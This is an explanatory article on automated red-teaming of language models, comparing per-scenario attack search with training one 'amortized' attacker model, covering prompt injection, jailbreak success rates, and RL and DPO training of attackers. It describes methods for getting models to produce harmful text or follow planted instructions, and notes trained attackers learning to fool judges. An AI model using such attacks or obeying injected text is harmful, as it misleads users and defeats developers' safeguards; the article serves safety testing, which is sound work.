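# Amortized red-teaming: training one attacker model to find failures across many scenarios

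## Automated red-teaming and the choice between searching and training

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone with worse intentions does. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) defines it in artificial intelligence as any structured effort, by people or other AI systems, to explore the risks of a new model. Developers use the results to measure how often a model fails and to train the next version.

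OpenAI relied mostly on people for its earliest red-teaming. Automated red-teaming instead uses a program, often another language model, which can produce thousands of attacks. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of more than 120 papers, treats the task as a search problem in which the program must find, among a vast number of possible inputs, those that make the model misbehave. Testers can run a new search for each situation, or they can train a single model that produces attacks for many situations.

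### The parts of a test

Suppose a company gives its staff a language model assistant that can read documents and edit calendars. An employee asks it to summarize a supplier's report, but an outsider has added a sentence to the report instructing the assistant to put an invented lunch on the employee's calendar. The assistant passes if it writes the summary and leaves the calendar alone, and fails if it adds the lunch.

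The assistant is the target, the system under test. The attacker is the model or procedure that wrote the planted sentence. The scenario is the starting situation, which fixes the goal (a false calendar entry), the context (the employee's request, the report, the assistant's tools) and what the attacker may control (one sentence of the report). A judge decides whether the attack succeeded. In this example the judge could be a few lines of code that inspect the calendar, but in other scenarios it may be a trained classifier or another language model.

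Real tests are set up in much the same way. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, ran its experiments in AgentDojo, an open framework with simulated office, travel, messaging and banking environments. As CAISI describes in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the user gives the target a legitimate task in each scenario, and the target encounters data containing an attack that directs it to a different, malicious task. The attack succeeds if the target completes the malicious task.

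An attacker free to rewrite the whole situation could "succeed" by changing things no outsider could reach. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model trained at OpenAI that may alter only one tool response, such as the text returned when the target runs a search, or a small set of unprivileged files. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules.

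### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the user asks for something the model should refuse, such as instructions for a crime, and phrases or disguises the request so that the model complies. In a prompt injection, text from a third party redirects the model away from what the user wanted. The office assistant suffered a prompt injection, because the employee asked for nothing improper. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares the technique to phishing emails, which trick people into giving away sensitive information. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective attacks seen in real use increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories.

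Usage varies slightly. Wallace and colleagues call the third-party case an indirect injection, and add a direct kind in which users themselves try to override the product developer's instructions. In both kinds, the attack gets a lower level of authority to overrule a higher one, with the developer ranked above the user and the user above any document the model reads.

The difference between jailbreaks and injections affects how a tester builds an attacker. In a jailbreak, the harm is in the answer, so a judge must read it and decide whether it actually provides what was requested. An injection often leaves a trace that a program can check, such as a sent message or a deleted file. *Agent Against Agent* (2026), which presents a prompt-injection system, describes the two as fundamentally different problems, whereas Wallace and colleagues want one attacker that can find both.

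### How a model writes, and how training changes it

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and appends it to the text. Because the draw is random, the model may refuse an input once and comply with it the next time.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a new, usually much smaller, set of examples. It adjusts the model's internal numbers so that outputs like those in the examples become more likely. An attacker fine-tuned on successful attacks will tend to write more attacks like them.

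Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores, so it needs no examples to copy. The model produces an output, some procedure scores it, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. For an attacker, the score can come from the judge. The attacker writes an attack, the target responds, and the judge scores the attack higher if it succeeds.

### Attack success rate

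The usual measure of an attacker, and of a target's resistance, is the attack success rate (ASR): the share of scenarios in which at least one of N attempts succeeds. The N has to be part of the statement, because ASR rises with it. If each attempt on a scenario succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then one attempt fails with probability 1 − p and all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

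1 − (1 − p)^N.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) consider an attack that succeeds with probability p = 1% on each attempt. Making 90 attempts gives about a 60% chance of at least one success, even though the chance on each attempt is still 1%.

Comparing attack methods that were allowed different numbers of attempts can be badly misleading. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a study that had reported 89% success for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. The first figure came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request, the second from a single response. Even a method with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent a set of unaltered requests to an open model, Llama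 2 7B, 50 times each, with settings that made its output highly variable. The judge found at least one success for 83% of the requests. In another study, which used a somewhat different judge, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% on the same model. Any attacker allowed many attempts should therefore have to do better than simply repeating the unaltered request.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but an attacker that sees each result and revises its next attempt can do better. Wallace and colleagues found that one untrained attacker achieved a higher ASR by revising its attempts in sequence than by making independent attempts with the same number of queries to the target.

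It also holds for a single scenario, and scenarios differ. CAISI attempted attacks for five malicious tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each try, almost all of them would have succeeded within 25 tries. The chance of success evidently varies between cases, from attacks that work almost at once to attacks that keep failing however often they are repeated.

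Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports both the share of attempts that succeed and the number of scenarios with at least one success. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report that accompanies a model) covers a prompt-injection test with 40 coding scenarios and 200 attempts at each. Without extra safeguards, and with the model reasoning before it answered, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, or about 45 of 8,000, and 13 scenarios had at least one success. If all the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, about 27 would have had a success, so the successes were concentrated. Attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.03% of attempts and in 23 scenarios. The success rate per attempt therefore fell more than twelvefold from the older model to the newer one, while the number of scenarios with a success fell by less than half. Someone deciding whether an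 attacker can get in at all will care more about the scenario count.

All the results above count an attack as successful if the judge did. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight jailbreak methods on three open models with 50 requests each, and scored the results with three different judges. One method translates the requests into languages with little training data. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96%) according to a judge that only looks for refusal phrases, but in 4 (2.7%) according to a language model asked whether the answer was specific and convincing. When the researchers read the final responses from one target, they found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English.

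Such errors add up over repeated attempts. By the same formula, if a judge wrongly reports success 1% of the time, then after 90 attempts per scenario it will credit an attacker with breaking about 60% of scenarios, even on a target that never fails. If the judge's verdicts are also the training reward, the attacker will learn to produce whatever the judge counts as a success, even when the judge is wrong.

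### Five hundred searches or one trained attacker

A tester with 500 scenarios for the office assistant, and a target that will change next month, can run a separate search for each scenario or train one attacker and apply it to all 500. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) draws the same distinction between existing methods in which a language model refines its attack anew for each test case, without training the attacker, and those that use reinforcement learning to improve an attacker over many cases.

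*SecPO* (2026), a method for making models resist injections, uses per-scenario search to generate its training attacks. For each example, it runs eight searches in parallel for 30 rounds, which takes 240 responses from the target. At that rate, 500 scenarios would take 120,000 target responses, plus the compute for the attacker and the judge. The search for each scenario uses nothing learned from earlier ones, and if the target changes, the tester may have to repeat all the searches. But the tester can start right away, and each search adapts to its own scenario.

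Training an attacker model moves most of the computation to the beginning. The result is called an amortized attacker because the computation used to train it is spread over many scenarios. That can be a very large amount, and Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red with computing power on the scale of some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. They argue that optimizing each attack separately often requires access to the target's internals, takes many queries, and yields attacks that transfer poorly to new models and settings. Because they built the alternative, their criticisms of the older methods need checking against direct comparisons. Testers can also combine training with searching, as GPT-Red does when it tries out attacks on the target and revises them before submitting one.

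Whether searching or training is better depends on how strong the attacks are relative to the resources they require, how wide a range of failures they uncover, and how long the attacker stays useful.

Comparing attack methods by strength per unit of computation requires their ASRs at the same number of attempts, under the same judge, and the total computation each one used. Counting queries to the target is not enough. Nguyen and colleagues point out that two methods that draw the same number of responses can differ greatly in computation, because one may use auxiliary models or long optimization runs. For a trained attacker, the total also includes training, and training's share per scenario depends on how many scenarios the tester has.

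ASR does not measure the variety of attacks. An attacker that breaks all 500 scenarios with one idea scores 100%, as does one that breaks them with fifty, but the developer who repairs the target learns far more from the second. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that automated attackers typically either repeat known strategies or produce novel attacks that do not work. Lin and colleagues found that automated search methods often lack diversity too, so the problem is not limited to trained attackers.

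Useful life matters because targets change quickly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 is dated July 24, 2026, and its card for Claude Mythos 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 appeared on September 22, with results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it reports. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next pair of models on November 9. A tester who follows one line of these models has about two months before its successor arrives.

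Reusing an attacker on newer models also makes results harder to interpret. In the coding test with 40 scenarios, the testers had optimized the attacker against an earlier set of models before using it on the new ones. A low success rate on a new model may mean that the model is more robust or that the attacks no longer suit it, and testers can't tell which from the rate alone. CAISI encountered this problem with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Human red-teamers then developed new attacks against that model, using some of the user tasks and reserving others for the test, and the best of these attacks succeeded 81% of the time.

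## What it means to amortize an attack search

A per-scenario search optimizes an input, whereas training optimizes a model that writes inputs.

### Two optimization problems

Let s be a scenario and x an input the attacker may place in it, such as the sentence planted in the supplier's report. Let r(x, s) be the expected failure, which is the probability that the judge counts the attack as a success when the target receives x in scenario s. It is a probability because the target's output is random.

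Estimating r(x, s) takes repeated trials because a single success is weak evidence. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) send each attack to a target several times with different random seeds and average the verdicts. According to *The Great Pretender* (2026), a method's ASR can drop sharply when each attack has to succeed repeatedly, because this excludes attacks that succeeded once by luck.

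A per-scenario search solves a separate problem for each s:

x*(s) = the x that maximizes r(x, s).

Nobody can check every possible text, so in practice a search returns the best input it has found when its budget runs out.

An amortized attacker is a probability distribution π(x | s), the probability of writing x given s. A language model already has this form, since it writes one text or another at random depending on the description it receives. Training fits the model's parameters θ (its internal numbers) once, by maximizing

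E_s [ E_{x ~ π_θ(x | s)} [ r(x, s) ] ],

where E stands for an average. The inner average runs over the inputs the attacker might write for one scenario, and the outer one over the scenarios in the training collection. All scenarios share the same θ. For a new scenario there is nothing left to optimize: the model reads the description and writes an attack.

*AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) states both problems formally for jailbreaks. Training its attacker against a target with 7 billion parameters took about 16 hours on two GPUs. The trained attacker then wrote each attack in one or two seconds, while the search methods it was compared with took 20 minutes or more per request. The training time averages about two minutes per request over 500 requests, but almost 20 minutes over 50, which cancels most of the saving.

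### The idea's origin in statistics

Statisticians often have to infer something hidden from something observed, such as the digit and the handwriting style behind a grid of pixels. The exact answer is a probability distribution that is usually too hard to compute, so variational inference looks for the closest fit within a simpler family of distributions. Finding that fit is an optimization problem, and a collection of 50,000 images means solving 50,000 of them. Amortized inference instead trains one network to output the solution for any image it is given.

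Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, call the usual inference algorithms memoryless, because answering the same question twice takes as much computation as answering two different ones. They argue that people reuse their earlier reasoning. In their experiments, people judged which officers in a military hierarchy would defect after an enemy had tried to bribe them. Participants answered a complicated question faster if they had already answered a simpler one that was part of it.

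*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) extends the idea to any family of related optimization problems and traces the term to work on variational inference. In one example, a trained network solves a batch of 1,024 inference problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds. *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) applied amortized inference to language models, training them to sample texts that would otherwise require a slow procedure for each new input. *AdvPrompter*, which Amos co-wrote, describes its attacker as an instance of amortized optimization. In amortized red-teaming, the scenario takes the place of the image and the attack takes the place of the solution.

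### The amortization gap

Sharing one set of parameters can cost the attacker some strength. For a scenario s, the amortization gap is

max_x r(x, s) − E_{x ~ π_θ(x | s)} [ r(x, s) ],

the success probability of the best possible attack minus the average success probability of the attacks the shared model writes.

Suppose attack A works 90% of the time in one scenario and 10% of the time in another, and attack B does the reverse. Separate searches find A for the first scenario and B for the second, and succeed 90% of the time in both. A trained attacker that has learned which attack to use in each scenario does equally well, so the gap between it and the separate searches is zero. An attacker that always writes A has no gap in the first scenario and a gap of 80 percentage points in the second.

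One source of the gap is limited capacity, since the model may be too small or too simple to represent the rule that links scenarios to their best attacks. In *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) measured the gap in image models by comparing the network's solution for each image with one found by optimizing for that image separately. The amortization gap made up about half of the total inference error on handwritten digits and over 70% on simplified color photographs. When they enlarged the network, the gap on pictures of clothing shrank by about a quarter.

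The other source is limited training. Even a large enough model may not learn the rule from a finite set of scenarios and a finite number of updates. Extra capacity can make this worse. Cremer and colleagues found that their larger network overfitted, meaning that it fitted its training images but did worse on held-out ones. A small gap on the training scenarios is therefore weak evidence of a small gap on new ones, and a tester has to measure both.

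A gap can also arise because the attacker lacks information. If the input to the attacker in the example doesn't identify which of the two scenarios it faces, it will succeed half the time on average however it mixes A and B, and a bigger model would not help. *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (2021) analyzes this problem in statistics, where cases that give the network identical inputs must share one compromise solution. In a time-series experiment in *Amortized Variational Inference* (2023), even a relatively large network could not close the gap when given only the current observation, but a relatively small one closed it when also given the previous observation. For an attacker, the missing information might be the list of tools the target can use.

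The gap cannot be negative by definition, since no attack beats the best one. But testers never know the best attack, so they can only compare the trained attacker with what a real search found, and the trained attacker can beat a poor search. Amos points out that a search may get stuck on a problem where an amortized method does well, because the amortized method uses what other problems have in common.

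*AdvPrompter* compared a trained attacker with per-request searches against Vicuna-7b, using the requests the attacker was trained on. The trained attacker succeeded with 57% of single attempts, while the strongest per-request search succeeded with 99%. Ten attempts per request raised the trained attacker to 93%, according to a judge that only checked for refusal phrases. Since each further attempt takes a second or two, an amortized attacker can make up for weaker attacks by producing more of them.

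### How many samples it takes

How far extra samples help depends on the chance that one of them works. For a given scenario, call this chance α. It is the inner average in the training objective, the mean of r(x, s) over the inputs the attacker writes. By the formula for repeated attempts, the probability that at least one of N independent samples succeeds is

1 − (1 − α)^N.

*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) uses this formula to argue that sampling can replace searching whenever α is not negligible. With N = 100 samples, the chance of at least one success is about 87% if α = 0.02 and about 10% if α = 0.001. Reaching a 95% chance takes 149 samples at α = 0.02 and about 3,000 at α = 0.001.

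The formula holds only if the N attempts differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test in which the attack produced a single text for each request and the target ran with its randomness switched off, so a hundred attempts amounted to little more than one attempt repeated. The paper recommends reporting how many distinct responses the attempts produced. A trained attacker that writes nearly the same attack every time has a similar problem.

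The average of α across scenarios can mislead because α varies between them. Suppose α is 0.2 in half the scenarios and 0 in the other half. The average is 0.1, but the attacker never succeeds in half the scenarios, however many samples it draws.

The training objective averages the success of single samples, so it can give a higher score to the attacker that is worse for a tester who can make many attempts. The attacker just described scores 0.1, while an attacker with α = 0.05 in every scenario scores only 0.05. With 100 samples per scenario, however, the second attacker breaks over 99% of scenarios and the first breaks 50%.

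Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) report something like this in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, which tested several attack methods against GPT-4.1-mini on 159 harmful requests. On the first attempt, a trained attacker called ADV-LLM did better than a crude method that randomly alters letters and capitalization. By the fifteenth attempt the crude method was ahead, and after 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. This may be partly because ADV-LLM was trained against a different model, Llama 3 8B. It succeeded on every request against the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. Training also doesn't always produce this concentration, since another trained attacker, Jailbreak-R1, succeeded on practically all the requests against GPT-4.1-mini.

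Feng and colleagues also worked out how ASR grows when α varies between scenarios. They assume α follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of scenarios still unbroken after N attempts then falls roughly in proportion to N^(−b), where b is small if many scenarios have an α close to zero. With b = 0.5, halving the unbroken share takes four times as many attempts. If α were the same everywhere, the unbroken share would shrink much faster, by a constant factor with every attempt.

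Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Plugging each request's observed success rate into the formula gave an average error of 12 points. This simpler method treats a request with no success in 100 attempts as unbreakable, although an attack with α = 0.001 will fail 100 times in a row about 90% of the time. However, the beta assumption leaves no room for scenarios where α is exactly zero, so it implies that enough attempts will break everything.

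### What does not count as an amortized attacker

A universal attack string is one text optimized to work across many scenarios. This also spreads the computation of one search over those scenarios, but the search maximizes the average of r(x, s) using the same x for every scenario. In the example with attacks A and B, neither attack averages more than 50% when used in every scenario. A fixed string cannot adapt to the request it accompanies, and Paulus and colleagues trained their attacker to overcome this limitation.

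Some trained attackers ignore the scenario as well. *Active Attacks* (2025) trains a model to write prompts that draw harmful responses of any kind, without giving it a particular goal as input. This suits a developer who wants a broad sample of failures, but not one who wants to test for a specific failure, such as whether an outsider can falsify a calendar entry. The attacker in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) takes a goal described in ordinary language, so it fits the definition π(x | s).

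A stored library is a fixed collection of attacks that worked before. Trying them on a new scenario takes little compute, but the library cannot produce new attacks. Paulus and colleagues make this criticism of Rainbow Teaming, a method that fills a grid of attack styles and types of harm. They argue that the grid is only as useful as the styles and harms it contains.

A language model that is instructed to write attacks, but not trained to, has the right form for amortization because its output depends on the scenario. However, its parameters haven't been fitted to the target's failures. This makes it the natural baseline for a trained attacker, and it is not a trivial one. Paulus and colleagues found that the untrained version of their attacker also succeeded on more requests as they drew more samples. Freenor and colleagues take a middle course by optimizing the model's instructions rather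 than its parameters. All scenarios then share those instructions, much as they would share trained parameters.

The method in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* is a borderline case. It samples attacks from a general-purpose model that was never trained to attack anything, and the paper calls this amortized because it needs no separate search for each request. The method requires no training beyond what was already done to build the model.

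### Starting a search from a trained attacker

In a warm start, the trained attacker writes a first version of the attack, and a short search then improves it for the scenario at hand. Amos distinguishes fully amortized models, which never evaluate the objective once trained, from semi-amortized models, which evaluate it while solving each new problem. In red-teaming, evaluating the objective means querying the target and the judge. GPT-Red is semi-amortized because it tries out attacks and revises them.

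A simple warm start trains the attacker to write good first versions without accounting for the search that follows. Semi-amortized training usually scores the result after the revisions, so it rewards an attack that fails as written but needs only one change to work, which a simple warm start would treat as worthless. Amos cites an experiment in variational inference in which training through the refinement steps helped, but this usually takes more computation.

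Paulus and colleagues tested a combination of this kind by having their trained attacker propose the candidates that AutoDAN, an existing per-request search, evaluates at each step. The trained attacker therefore guides the whole search as well as starting it. On 20 requests, the combined method succeeded about as often as the original AutoDAN, or more often, and ran roughly ten times faster. In a typical setting, it needed 48 candidates per step instead of 512.

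There is similar evidence from statistics. In *Foundation Posteriors for Approximate Probabilistic Inference*, Wu and Goodman (2022) trained one network to solve inference problems for many different probabilistic programs, which are models written as computer code. The network could handle a new program immediately, but using its answer as a starting point for further optimization gave the best results over a wide range of running times. *Amortized Variational Inference* shows theoretically that in some models no network, however large, can close the amortization gap, but a separate optimization afterwards can.

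### Scenarios, targets and time

So far the target has been fixed and only the scenario has changed. A tester may also want to reuse one attacker on several targets. If r_t(x, s) is the expected failure of target t, training can average r_t(x, s) over targets as well as scenarios, so the training compute is shared among the targets.

Wu and Goodman's network likewise amortizes both across the questions one can ask about a program and across programs. They assume that a new program resembles the training programs, and call the problem unsolvable otherwise. Amortizing an attacker requires a similar assumption about new targets. The attacker also needs some way to tell targets apart, from a description or from their responses. Otherwise, it is limited to attacks that work tolerably on all of them. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* reuses the same samples on many targets without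 adapting them, arguing that models trained on overlapping data respond similarly to the same prompts.

Amortizing over time means using today's attacker on next month's version of the target. That version does not exist yet, so the tester cannot include it in the training average. The tester also cannot treat it as a random draw from the same population as earlier targets, because the developer may have trained it to resist the attacks this attacker found.

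## How one attacker is trained for many scenarios

To train an attacker, the developer repeatedly picks a scenario, generates attacks, runs the target on them, scores the responses and updates the attacker. The target stays the same throughout, unlike in self-play, where the developer trains it too.

### From prompting to reinforcement learning

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) compared four ways of getting a language model to write attacks. The attacker was Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and it wrote opening questions meant to draw offensive replies from a chatbot also built on Gopher. They fine-tuned a smaller model to recognize offensive remarks and used it to judge the replies.

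The researchers began with prompting alone. Gopher generated 500,000 questions to ask someone, and the judge classified 3.7% of the chatbot's replies as offensive, which gave more than 18,000 failures. The researchers then put five of the generated questions at a time into the attacker's instructions as examples, favoring those that had drawn offensive replies. The new questions drew offensive replies more often and were about as varied as the first set.

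For supervised learning, they fine-tuned Gopher on the questions that had worked. The resulting attacker succeeded about as often as the one with examples in its instructions, but its questions were less varied. This method trains the attacker only on past successes, so it learns nothing from failures, and a question that worked once by luck counts as much as one that nearly always works.

Reinforcement learning avoids these limits because the attacker keeps writing new questions and the judge keeps scoring them. Perez and colleagues started from the fine-tuned attacker and used a reward that rose with the judge's confidence that the reply was offensive. Over 40% of the most aggressive version's questions drew offensive replies, more than ten times the rate of prompting alone, but 78% of its questions contained the same word. A more restrained version wrote questions about as effective and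 as varied as those of paid human testers.

These attackers had one goal and always received the same instruction. An amortized attacker trains on many scenarios, which will differ in difficulty.

### One round of training

In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (2026) describe a loop that trains one attacker on many goals. Their target was a financial-services application with guardrails, which are filters on a model's inputs and outputs. In each round, a generator supplies four goals, the attacker writes 12 attacks for each, and a scorer rates every response between 0 and 1. The program then discards near-duplicates and attacks whose tests failed for technical reasons, and updates the attacker once before the next round. Fifty rounds produce 2,400 attacks.

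The update compares each attack only with the others written for the same goal. If attack x_i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + 0.1),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in that group. The update raises the log-probability of x_i in proportion to A_i, or lowers it if A_i is negative. Suppose one of the 12 attacks earns 1 and the others earn 0. The successful attack has an advantage of about 2.4 and each failure about −0.2, so the update pushes strongly toward the success and slightly away from each failure.

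Comparing rewards within a group is useful when goals differ in difficulty, because a reward of 0.5 may be excellent for a well-defended goal and poor for an easy one. Without the subtraction, training could strongly reinforce an attack merely because its goal was easy, which would add noise. An older method, PPO, trains a separate model to estimate the expected reward. *PISmith* (2026) explains that the newer GRPO uses the group's own rewards instead, which removes the need for the extra model. Liu and colleagues use a simplified form of GRPO.

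If all 12 attacks earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. This happens often early in training. When each attack has a 1% chance of success and failures earn nothing, only about 11% of groups contain a success. Liu and colleagues reduce the problem by rewarding the attacker more for a response that partly engages with the request than for a flat refusal. *Learning to Inject* (2026), on prompt injection, adds a learned feedback signal to make the attacker's rewards denser. The NVIDIA attacker in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* earns a small reward just for writing an attack in the right format. Another option is to train against a weakly defended target alongside the real one, but according to *PISmith*, this requires more computation and the attacker still gets too few rewards on hard tests.

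An attacker may also refuse to write attacks, since most available models have had safety training. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), attackers trained to elicit a single harmful behavior often refused the task, earned no reward and learned nothing. Attackers trained on many behaviors overcame their refusal. A plausible explanation is that a mixed collection contains some requests mild enough for the attacker to attempt, and it then starts attempting the others too. Training on many scenarios can therefore help an attacker get started, as well as save computation. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by starting from a model whose refusals someone else had already removed.

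### The penalty for moving away from a reference model

With reward as the only objective, the attacker can drift toward any text that scores well, including nonsense that happens to confuse the judge. Most methods therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the attacker as it was before reinforcement learning. The usual objective is to maximize

E_s [ E_{x ~ π_θ(x | s)} [ R(x, s) ] − β · KL( π_θ(· | s) ‖ π_ref(· | s) ) ].

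The two averages are the same as before. R(x, s) is the expected reward for attack x in scenario s. It equals r(x, s), the judge's success probability, if the reward is simply the verdict, but it can also include partial credit. π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the price of departing from it. The KL divergence measures the size of the departure:

KL = E_{x ~ π_θ(x | s)} [ log π_θ(x | s) − log π_ref(x | s) ].

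It is zero when the two models are equally likely to write any given text, and it grows as the attacker favors texts that the reference model would rarely write.

Suppose the reference model writes a certain kind of attack once in 1,000 texts, and only this kind succeeds, earning a reward of 1. An attacker that writes only these attacks, with the same relative frequencies as the reference model, has a KL divergence from it of log 1,000, about 6.9. The change is worthwhile at β = 0.1, where the penalty is 0.69, but not at β = 0.2, where the penalty is 1.38 and exceeds the reward.

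The attacker can also move part of the way. The distribution that maximizes the objective is

π*(x | s) ∝ π_ref(x | s) · exp( R(x, s) / β ),

so each text keeps its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. In the example, the best attacker writes the successful kind 96% of the time at β = 0.1 and 13% of the time at β = 0.2. A small β therefore favors high-scoring attacks at the expense of variety. The aggressive and restrained attackers of Perez and colleagues differed only in the weight of this penalty.

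Under this formula, an attack that the reference model would almost never write may stay rare even if its reward is high. Values of β from different studies are hard to compare because the studies scale the reward and the divergence differently. For instance, Liu and colleagues use β = 0.02 but average the divergence over an attack's tokens instead of summing it.

### Investigator agents

Training can also begin by teaching the attacker to work backward from the target's responses, as Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) did in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*. Their attacker, which they call an investigator, receives a description of a desired behavior and writes a prompt that should produce it. The description can be the exact text the target should output or a rubric, which pairs a question about the response with the answer it should receive. The main target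 was Llama 3.1 8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, and the attacker started from the same model.

Finding a prompt that leads to a given response is hard, but running the target on a prompt is easy. Li and colleagues therefore took existing prompts, recorded the target's response to each, and fine-tuned the attacker to predict the prompt from the response. For the jailbreak tests, they used about 110,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. This reverse model writes prompts on the right topic, but they often fail to produce the exact response.

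The next stage is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one better than the other. The attacker writes several prompts for a desired response y. In each pair, the winner x_w is the prompt that gives y the higher probability under the target, and x_l is the loser. Training maximizes the average of

log σ( β [ log( π_θ(x_w | y) / π_ref(x_w | y) ) − log( π_θ(x_l | y) / π_ref(x_l | y) ) ] ),

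where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The expression grows when the attacker makes the winner more likely relative to the loser than the reference model does. DPO approximately maximizes the objective with the KL penalty, but needs only comparisons between prompts.

Here the reward is log p(y | x), the log-probability that the target answers prompt x with y. If β is 1 and the reference model is the target's own distribution over prompts, p(x), the formula for the best attacker becomes π*(x | y) ∝ p(x) · p(y | x). By Bayes' rule, this is the probability that the prompt was x, given that the response was y. The best attacker would therefore infer a hidden cause, the prompt, from an observation, the response, which is the kind of problem amortized inference was invented for.

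In practice, DPO often settled on one kind of prompt, such as asking the target to repeat the desired text. That works, but it reveals little about the target's other weaknesses. Li and colleagues therefore trained several attackers in successive rounds, starting each time from the reverse model. From the second round on, the reward is

log p(y | x) − λ log p̄(x | y),

where p̄ is the average of the attackers from earlier rounds and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A prompt that the earlier attackers would readily write has a high p̄ and so loses reward. Once the first round had found repetition, later rounds had to find something else, such as an opening that leads naturally into the desired text. The final attacker is a mixture of the attackers from all the rounds.

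This procedure follows the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 method that optimizes a complicated objective by solving a series of simpler problems and averaging their solutions. The complicated part here is entropy, which measures how widely an attacker spreads its outputs. The slope of entropy with respect to the probability of a text is −log p̄(x | y) − 1, which, apart from a constant, is the extra term in the reward. The ordinary objective uses one number, β, to both encourage variety and keep the text natural, whereas the Frank-Wolfe version allows a separate number for each.

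Li and colleagues tested the method on five sets of behaviors. One contained 4,096 continuations of ordinary web text whose original openings were known. Two came from AdvBench, a jailbreak benchmark: 574 harmful sentences that the target had to reproduce exactly, and 50 harmful requests that it should refuse. The last two used rubrics. One contained 3,600 false claims, based on common misconceptions, for the target to support, and the other contained 3,804 descriptions of abnormal behavior from a psychiatric manual.

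On the web texts, the reverse model's best prompts gave the desired continuation an average log-probability of −0.844. DPO raised this to −0.621, and the mixture from all rounds reached −0.528. The mixture's average prompt scored lower than DPO's alone (−1.150 against −0.922), but its prompts were more varied, so the best of several scored higher.

The results on the other sets, with 25 candidate prompts per behavior, were as follows.

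| Test set | Reverse model | After DPO | All rounds combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentences | 2.6% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Harmful requests | 42% | 98% | 98% |
| False claims | 81.7% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| Abnormal behavior | 75.5% | 80.6% | 80.7% |

DPO greatly raised the success rate on the harmful sentences, which ordinary conversations rarely contain. It added only two points on the false claims, because the reverse model already did well on them. The later rounds barely changed the success rates, but they made the attacks more varied. On the harmful requests, entropy rose from 0.299 after DPO to 2.079 for the mixture. Different rounds also succeeded on different false claims. Pooling 25 prompts from each of three rounds raised the success rate to 93%, although this tripled the number of attempts.

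An attacker trained directly to maximize the judge's score for the final response did no better than the reverse model. The researchers got better results by splitting the task between two models. One writes a response that satisfies the rubric, and the other finds a prompt that leads to that response. The second model's reward can then be the probability of that response, which is more informative than the judge's score.

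After too many repetitions of DPO, the attacker's performance could drop sharply and it wrote gibberish, probably because its training pairs had become too similar. Even an attacker with 1 billion parameters elicited all the harmful sentences from the 8-billion-parameter target and succeeded on 84% of the harmful requests.

The DPO attacker's prompts also worked on some models it had not trained against. For the harmful requests, they succeeded 98% of the time on a 70-billion-parameter model from the same Llama family, up to 28% on GPT-4o and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because WildChat may contain human-written jailbreaks, the researchers repeated the test with an attacker whose reverse model had learned from a synthetic collection instead. This attacker still succeeded on 100% of requests against the original target, but on at most 8% against GPT-4o and 0% against Claude. The reverse model's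 training data therefore affected how well the attacks transferred to other models.

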